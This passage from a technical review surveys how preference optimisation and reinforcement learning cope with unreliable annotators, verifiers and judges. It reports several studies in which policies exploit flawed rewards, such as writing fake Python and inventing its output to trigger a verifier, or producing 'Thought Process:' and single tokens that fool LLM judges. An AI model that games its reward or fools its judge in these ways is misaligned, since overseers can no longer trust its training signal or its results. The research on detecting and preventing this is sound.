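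Suppose the policy gives a recorded preference only a 20% chance of being right. If the label comes from an annotator who is 70% reliable, its weight is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.3}\approx0.37$$

If the annotator is 95% reliable, the weight is 0.83. The formula is the log-odds rule with two voters, the annotator and the policy. The policy's log-odds of −1.39 outweigh the 0.85 of a 70% reliable annotator but not the 2.94 of a 95% reliable one.

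The weight also determines how strongly the label moves the policy. In ordinary DPO this strength is $1-p$, or 0.8 here. In RE-PO it is $w-p$, which is 0.17 for the 70% reliable annotator and 0.63 for the 95% reliable one. With the DPO loss, an implausible label from an annotator whose $\eta_k$ is above 50% loses most of its influence but still moves the policy slightly towards the annotator's choice, because $w$ is always greater than $p$. Cao and colleagues write that a very low weight flips the direction of training, but with this loss that can happen only if $\eta_k$ is below 50%.

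Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related methods (IPO, SimPO and CPO), which use different losses on the same kind of preference pairs. They trained two models on prompts from UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with one from a reference model. The table gives win rates adjusted for length.

| Method | Mistral-7B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
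|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard version in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 points on average, though label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. Robust DPO scored 28.1% with Mistral and 37.3% with Llama, below ordinary DPO both times. RE-PO's largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, probably overstates its benefit, because it comes from the best of the settings that Cao and colleagues tried on the same benchmark. The other settings gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

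These results also don't test whether RE-PO can distinguish reliable annotators from unreliable ones. The UltraFeedback data doesn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as if they came from one person. Any gain came from comparing each label with the preference implied by the policy.

MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, is a better test. Training on it with RE-PO instead of ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different judge. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label. Testing that would require a third run on MultiPref that assigns all annotators the same reliability.

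### The policy helps to grade its own training labels

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The main condition is that the policy is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the true preferences, but a policy that met this condition wouldn't need the labels. The probabilities also can't all be 50%, because they would then give no evidence about which labels are correct.

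If the policy is wrong, training can underestimate a good annotator's reliability. Suppose an expert labels only one kind of question, always correctly, and the policy gives each of these labels a 20% chance of being right. If the expert's estimated reliability starts at 90%, each label gets a weight of 0.69. The average weight becomes the new reliability estimate, which lowers the next weights to 0.36 and those after that to 0.12. Once the estimate falls below 50%, training starts to push the policy away from the expert's answers. This example uses full updates and holds the policy fixed. In practice, the estimate changes more slowly, and the expert's early labels may correct the policy before this happens.

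RE-PO is most likely to assign low confidence to an expert's labels where the policy is wrong, which is where those labels are most valuable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to assign high confidence to wrong labels. They saw no sign of this failure when starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

They also tested the method by adding random mistakes to copies of a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the known error rates. However, random mistakes are the easiest kind for this method. If the policy and an annotator both prefer long answers, the policy will agree with that annotator's mistakes and may give a lower rating to a colleague who chose the shorter, better response.

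RE-PO catches some real labelling mistakes. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a document's topic as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred response gives the right number but continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, several of them wrong. The rejected response gives the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct. A capable policy can detect such a blunder, but it may rate an expert's correction of a subtle error as equally implausible.

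### Using other annotators, and what each annotator knows

When several people label each pair, comparing their labels can show how reliable each person is, without using the policy. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Annotators mark one response as better, the other as better, or the two as tied. RGPO fits a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix for each annotator and drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. An annotator's reliability $q_j$ is the probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true labels.

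RGPO then gives each pair a weight that depends on how far its annotators agree. It ignores votes for a tie and computes the share $P$ of the total reliability that belongs to the annotators who chose one particular response. The agreement score is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the two sides have equal reliability. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is $\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(s/\lambda)\big)$, where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, $s$ is 0.03. With $\lambda=1$, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. The weight never falls below 0.5, so even the most contested pair that survives the first step keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

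The agreement score also discards some of the information in the Dawid–Skene estimates. Suppose three annotators with a reliability of 0.6 disagree with two whose reliability is 0.9. The reliabilities on each side add up to 1.8, so $s$ is zero and the pair gets the minimum weight. But if we ignore ties and treat the reliabilities as accuracies, the log-odds rule gives the two better annotators a 96% chance of being right. RGPO would probably pick their label but train on it as if the evidence were evenly balanced. Huang, Zong and colleagues report that RGPO outperforms widely used baselines.

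A fixed reliability also ignores how close the choice was. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates rewards and workers' competence together, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In this kind of model, worker $k$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(c_k\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

A worker with a competence $c_k$ of 0 is guessing. A worker with a competence of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2 points, but only 62% of the time when they differ by half a point. For a worker with a competence of 0.25, the figures are 62% and 53%. A mistake on a close pair therefore counts less against a worker than a mistake on an obvious one. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025), which is about evaluating generative models, also adds rater quality to the Bradley–Terry model, so that unreliable raters have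 less influence or none.

Even careful annotators can be unreliable on subjects they don't know. Someone who can't check a medical claim may choose the longer or more confident answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match their true preferences, given what they know. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The adjustment addresses a systematic error that a single flip rate misses, but it requires an estimate of what each annotator knows.

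### Should annotators correct the demonstrations instead?

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) questions whether unreliable preferences should train the policy at all. In its experiments, both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, with small language models standing in for fallible annotators. A small model learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second copy of the small model learned to compare responses. A larger model was trained on the flawed demonstrations, then on the flawed comparisons over several rounds of DPO.

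After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than the demonstrations it had learned from. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. This happened in all four settings: school mathematics (with two pairs of model sizes), database queries and safe instruction-following.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

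1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each.
2. Each model writes new responses to the prompts in the half it didn't see, so that it can't simply repeat errors it has memorised.
3. The annotator compares each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. The preferred new responses replace the old demonstrations, up to 15% of the dataset per round. If more qualify, the annotator's most confident choices go first.
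5. A fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the revised demonstrations.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion.

| Round | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Iterative label refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 38.5% |
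| 4 | 34.1% | 35.3% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because its correction assumes labels are flipped at random, while a small model's mistakes are systematic. If the annotator prefers the same wrong method every time, robust DPO trains the model more strongly towards that method. Performance declined least with conservative DPO, which trains the model less strongly towards the annotator's preferences.

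The penalty for moving away from the starting model creates a further problem. When an oracle made the comparisons, DPO worked well, and a weak penalty worked best. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty let the policy learn the annotator's mistakes, so only strong penalties gave any improvement. But a strong penalty prevents the large changes needed to undo what the model learned from bad demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this conflict because each round starts again from the pretrained model.

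The comparisons matter even though they are unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new responses without asking the annotator, performance fell. They argue that the dataset improves as long as the annotator picks the better response more than half the time. That is true only if the new responses are at least as accurate as the demonstrations on average. If 60% of the demonstrations and 40% of the new responses are correct, an annotator who is right 55% of the time would make the dataset worse.

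Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Asked to explain "random forest", one worker described a forest in nature. In the comparison stage, a worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. However, DPO's results were similar to those in the simulations with *reliable* comparisons, which suggests that the workers found comparing responses fairly easy even when rushed. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO and its variants, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

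### When disagreement isn't error

Any method that estimates reliability from agreement can score careful annotators as careless because they hold minority values. Suppose 80 annotators prefer blunt answers and 20 prefer tactful ones. Half of the answer pairs differ only in tone, and half only in factual accuracy. Each annotator chooses the tone they prefer 90% of the time and the more accurate answer 90% of the time.

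A model with one reliability per annotator would treat the blunt answers as correct. It would rate the majority 90% reliable and the minority 50%, since the minority matches the supposed truth on 90% of the factual pairs and 10% of the tone pairs. In RE-PO, a reliability of 50% makes $w$ equal to $p$, so the label has no effect on the policy. The minority would therefore lose its influence on factual questions too, although it is as accurate on them as the majority.

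Estimating reliability separately for each kind of question would restore the minority annotators' influence on factual questions. But RE-PO would then estimate their reliability on tone at 10%, so it would treat each of their votes for a tactful answer as evidence that the blunt one is better.

In the MultiPref experiment, RE-PO estimated high reliability for most annotators, but a persistent minority scored much lower. Cao and colleagues describe this minority as noisy. They also explain that RE-PO lowers an annotator's estimated reliability when the labels are systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences. Annotators with consistent but unusual tastes would therefore also score low, so the estimates alone can't show which of these annotators were careless.

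Huang, Zong and colleagues respond to the objection by writing that RGPO's hidden preference is only a statistical way to combine conflicting labels into a coherent signal, and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. This description is reasonable, but it changes only how the hidden preference is interpreted. If the hidden preference is a consensus, then $q_j$ measures how closely an annotator follows it, and RGPO still reduces the influence of people who don't.

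A better approach is to measure carelessness separately from agreement. Ye and colleagues screened their workers with questions that have clear answers, such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". A developer could also show annotators the same pair twice. Careless annotators will often contradict their earlier choice, while those with unusual tastes will usually repeat it. If an annotator passes both checks but keeps choosing tactful answers, those choices probably reflect a preference for tact rather than carelessness.

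*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes preserving disagreement by training several reward models, so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example, about four-fifths of the reward models would favour the blunt answer and one-fifth the tactful one. The paper proves that a small ensemble can represent a diverse population accurately. But an ensemble will reproduce careless votes as accurately as considered ones, so it still needs a separate check for carelessness. The policy also has to give each user one answer, and the 80/20 split doesn't determine whether everyone should get the blunt one.

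## What does reinforcement learning do with an imperfect reward?

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses that the source assesses, so training can increase the number of errors the source makes. When a verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. The verifier's false-positive rate can climb from 1% to nearly 100% even though the verifier hasn't changed. With a fixed preference dataset, the policy may learn from a wrong label, but training doesn't add more wrong labels.

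Random errors can't start this loop because the policy can't get more of them by writing differently. The error rates therefore stay the same throughout training, which makes their effect fairly easy to calculate.

### How J sets the direction of training

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are good, and $f$ the verifier's false-positive rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, a bad response earns $f$ on average and a good one, by the definition of J, earns $f+J$. Across many responses, the mean reward and its standard deviation are

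$$\bar r = f + Jp, \qquad s=\sqrt{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}$$

GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are

$$\text{good: }\frac{(f+J)-(f+Jp)}{s}=\frac{J(1-p)}{s}, \qquad \text{bad: }\frac{f-(f+Jp)}{s}=-\frac{Jp}{s}$$

and the gap between them is $J/s$. When half of the responses are good, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 2. The two MATH-500 verifiers discussed earlier would give 1.80 (the rule-based checker) and 1.02 (the language model).

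The gap determines how fast $p$ changes. Suppose the policy simply chooses between good and bad responses, and let $z$ be the log-odds of a good one. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of a good response in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers that of a bad one in proportion to $p$. Multiplying these effects by the average advantages, and by how often each kind of response occurs, gives a push on $z$ of $p(1-p)J/s$. Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies by $p(1-p)$ again:

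$$\frac{dp}{dt}\;\propto\;\frac{J}{s}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is positive, the policy learns and $p$ rises towards 1. If $J$ is zero, $p$ only drifts at random. If $J$ is negative, training rewards bad responses more than good ones and $p$ collapses towards 0.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards at various rates. Over two passes through the training data, accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with a sharp change at zero.

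They conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. That estimate leaves out $s$, which matters late in training. With a perfect verifier, $s$ shrinks as bad responses become rare, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. When 99% of responses are good, the gap is 10. If the verifier rejects 10% of good responses, J falls only to 0.9, but the gap falls to 2.9 because most of the variation in reward now comes from the verifier's mistakes.

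On hard tasks, false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, the Python model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula may explain this difference. If 15% of responses are good, the gap is 0.85 with a false-negative rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Swapping the two rates leaves J unchanged but lowers the gap to 0.63.

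Rad and colleagues' conclusion about fate also assumes unlimited training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, $p$ settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so $p$ settles at a lower level and longer training doesn't raise it.

### How much random error can a policy tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, rewarding each program by the share of its task's three unit tests that it passed. Each time a task came up, there was a set probability that they would invert every test result for all 16 programs sampled for it.

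At flip rates of up to 20%, the average reward on validation tasks stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 that the policy reached without flips. At 30% it was about two points lower. The true losses could be larger, since there were only a few runs per setting and 90 validation tasks. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The harm was clear at 40%, where the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and at 50%, where J is zero and the best score fell to 0.60. Even 0.60 is better than the untrained model's 0.49, probably because the flips did not affect a separate penalty for leaving out the code block.

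Occasionally inverting every reward in a group weakens the average gradient but doesn't change its direction. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 1, 1, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens 20% of the time, the average gradient is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% as strong as with clean rewards. If all 16 programs in a group are wrong, inverting their rewards gives them all a 1, and every advantage is still zero.

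Flipping the result of a single program can create a false contrast with the rest of its group. When a verifier mistakenly accepts one program in a group of 16 wrong ones, that program gets an advantage of +3.87. At a flip rate of 10%, flipping the results of individual programs lowered Qwen3's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping those of whole groups lowered it to 0.891. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern, but most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

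*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied noisy rewards in mathematics, also flipping them for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, and to 75.9% when none were flipped. At 50% it didn't learn, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4.

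One possible reason is that the formula describes only the average update. Individual updates fluctuate around that average, and Rad and colleagues show that the fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size. A policy that gets worse during a run of unfavorable updates may not recover, because there is nothing to reinforce on a prompt that it never solves.

The effect of noise also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs used a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no clipping (a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a response). Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test. Noise can also damage abilities that the training doesn't target. In experiments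 by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected verifier noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Errors that the policy can trigger or avoid

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic verifier errors on a task where the right answer is always known, adding and subtracting decimals (such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each using 64 new problems with four responses per problem. One verifier was an oracle, and the others were copies of it with a single flaw, such as accepting any response that contains the word "python". The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

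| Verifier's flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (oracle) | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
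| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |

Delay means the policy learns more slowly but eventually gets close to the oracle's result. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when its training with random rejections stopped. Systematic false negatives usually cause only delay, because the policy can learn to avoid them. It stops using the rejected format and then learns arithmetic as usual.

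A verifier that rejected every correct answer in English delayed training but did not prevent it, even though its false-negative rate was close to 100% at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, however, the policy cannot work around the error and learns nothing about that subject.

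When training plateaus, accuracy rises but levels off well below the oracle's result. One verifier that tolerated small numerical errors rewarded rough estimates as much as exact answers. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every response, so the model had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

In a collapse, accuracy falls during training. The policies rewarded for "python" learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output. One response gave −33.05 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

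J doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" verifier accepts every correct answer, so its J equals one minus its false-positive rate and can't be negative. Training changes how often the policy uses each approach, and an approach may succeed or fail. The formula is wrong because it assumes that training can directly change how often the policy is right. Suppose 95% of responses work step by step and are right 20% of the time, while the other 5% contain fake code and are always wrong. If the verifier accepts all the fake code and rejects every other wrong answer, its false-positive rate is 6% and J is 0.94. But working step by step receives an average reward of 0.2 and fake code receives 1, so training favours the fake code.

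### Which triggers cause collapse?

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words that guarantee a reward, yet the first left the policies far better than they started and the second ruined them. The policies rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word at the start of a normal solution, while "python" brought a different and much worse way of working with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ the advantage that response $i$ would get from an oracle. Then

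$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same problem. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of responses before training. These four show the main patterns:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
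|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions until the verifier accepted everything, which produced a plateau. "Let me verify" and "Reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage but had opposite outcomes. "Let me verify" was so rare at the start that correct answers, which also earn full reward, displaced it. "Reason step by" was more common, partly because the words come from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

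A low initial false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies, especially OLMo, ended up worse. Training probably pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

To exploit a flaw in the reward, the policy also has to produce responses that trigger it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the policies had difficulty producing responses in that range, and most runs were only delayed.

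Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all, probably because a trigger stops being worthwhile once solving the task properly earns the reward more often than the trigger does.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from one arithmetic task with artificial flaws.

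### Replacing the faulty verifier with an oracle

An oracle may be too expensive to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues trained mostly with a faulty verifier and replaced it with the oracle at regular intervals. Using the oracle at one step in every 10 meant that learning that would have plateaued was mostly just delayed. With the "python" verifier, one in 10 slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the oracle at every second step.

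In most of these runs, the trigger persisted, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to include the trigger in correct solutions. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, which made every advantage on its steps zero, so only the oracle steps updated the policy.

This also suggests why occasional oracle steps can't stop a collapse. The faulty verifier pushes the policy towards fake code nine times between one oracle step and the next. Once all four responses to a problem are wrong, the oracle has no correct response to reinforce.

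### Do policies find the flaws in real judges?

Real judges have triggers that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, describes the attacks with single symbols and stock openers mentioned earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that these attacks succeeded up to 95.1% of the time. Policies can also discover them on their own. When one policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

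In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the policies were stuck in this behaviour within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known triggers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

A verifier can be more accurate than another on a fixed test set and still be worse for training. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on existing responses but easier to exploit. When they trained with one fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the true reward diverged at around step 450.

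Plesner and colleagues saw a similar separation when they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. The policy had probably learned to exploit the smaller judge, but Plesner and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't identify a specific trigger.

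### Errors that belong to particular prompts

If the reward mistakenly favors a word like "python", the policy can earn reward on every prompt by using it. Errors in unit tests and answer keys usually affect a single task, which limits what the policy can gain from them on other tasks.

Zhang tested the effect of weak unit tests in a preregistered experiment. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests or an extended set of about 105 per task, in five runs of 400 steps each. On tasks not used in training, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, and the experiment ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points at the 95% level. Their training reward was 8.37 points higher, so the weak tests made the models look better than they were but had little effect on their ability.

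The policies didn't learn to produce more of the errors that the original tests missed. Among accepted programs, the share that failed the extended tests stayed flat over the 400 steps. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise for one model. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. When a correct program and a wrongly accepted one appear in the same group, both earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the mistake over the correct program.

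Harm was still possible, because in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests. But a wrong program for one task is rarely useful on another, which may explain why the damage didn't spread. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

Wrong reference answers did more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that 16.4% of the labels were correct in a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that a policy can learn well even when every label is wrong. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that the original checker had marked wrong, but some problems have several valid answers and the checker had missed equivalent forms. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for all the valid answers to each problem and removed every label that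 matched one. They then checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes in the matching.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong labels gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct labels. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy over five benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

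These labels are especially harmful because they match mistakes that the model already tends to make. On such a problem, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one. If 30% of the policy's wrong responses give that answer, J is −0.3. Because J is negative on every training problem, the formula predicts collapse on those problems. On the benchmarks, the policy was still more accurate than the untrained model with a single attempt per problem, presumably because the habit of boxing answers carries over to new problems but a wrong answer to one problem doesn't. With several attempts per problem, the policy's solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

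Random labels were even worse. With random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Almost no response matches such a label, so J is close to zero and the formula predicts only drift. But the rare accidental match, like the one wrongly accepted program among 16, gets a very large advantage, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

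Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled examples (62%). Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5 to 12% across five models. Changing the algorithm didn't help in the maths experiments with 50% wrong labels, where five improved versions of GRPO did about as well as the ordinary one. One of them corrects for known error rates, assuming that errors don't depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even when given the true rates.

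Random rewards have sometimes seemed almost as good as correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. One explanation is that clipping in the training algorithm reinforces habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, while random or incorrect ones brought at most small, unstable gains. Contamination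 can't fully explain the effect if, as a third group of researchers reports, random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. The cause is still disputed, but large gains on an old benchmark are poor evidence that a reward is good.

### Good enough or destructive?

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi argue that both can be right because the two groups studied different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and drew new flips each time, so the errors tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang's labels favoured the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang similarly object to Lv and colleagues' use of random flips to model a rule-based checker's mistakes, because those mistakes aren't random.

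The two papers also emphasise very different amounts of noise. Flipping 10% of rewards lowers scores by about 1 point, and having 10% of labels wrong lowers them by about 1.5 points. These results come from different tasks and models, but they don't seem to conflict sharply. "Destructive" describes the results with 50% or 100% wrong labels much better than those with 10%.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error determines what kind of harm it does, and its rate determines how much. This is more useful than a single threshold for acceptable noise, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematical tasks. For errors that the policy can exploit, no formula like Rad and colleagues' exists, so nobody can yet calculate in advance whether a particular judge will cause a plateau or a collapse.

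Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers estimate both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and track a trusted reward alongside the training reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted one stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

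## How can a checker, a reward model and a judge be combined into one reward?

A second source can catch the first one's errors, but only if the rule for combining them allows it. A poorly chosen rule can produce a worse reward than the better source alone.

### Require both, accept either, or take an average

With two accept-or-reject sources, a developer can reward a response only if both accept it, reward it if at least one does, or use the average of the two verdicts. Several other designs give the same rewards as one of these. A gate, which uses the second source only if the first accepts, is the same as requiring both. A cascade, which uses the second source only if the first rejects, is the same as accepting either, but it runs the second source less often. Taking the lowest verdict in a panel is the same as requiring every member to accept.

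Suppose verifier A accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, verifier B accepts 80% and 20%, and their errors are independent. Each has a J of 0.6, the difference between its two rates. Requiring both to accept passes 72% of good responses (0.9 × 0.8) and 6% of bad ones, for a J of 0.66. Requiring at least one to accept passes 98% of good responses and 44% of bad ones, for a J of 0.54.

The order depends on which kind of error the verifiers make. Writing $f$ for a false-positive rate and $m$ for a false-negative rate,

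$$J_{\text{both}}-J_{\text{either}} = J_A\,(f_B-m_B)+J_B\,(f_A-m_A)$$

Requiring both verifiers to accept a response works better when they accept too much, and requiring only one works better when they reject too much. If A instead accepted 70% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, its J would still be 0.6, but requiring both would give a combined J of 0.54 and requiring only one would give 0.66. So a response should have to pass both of two lenient judges, but only one of two strict checkers with different formatting rules.

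In GRPO, the learning signal depends on the spread of the rewards as well as on J. The table shows this signal for the original verifiers, measured as the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses.

| Reward | 10% of responses good | 50% good | 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| B alone | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Both must accept | 1.99 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
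| Either may accept | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2.06 |
| Average of the two verdicts | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Probability from Bayes' rule | 2.02 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
| *Perfect verifier* | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

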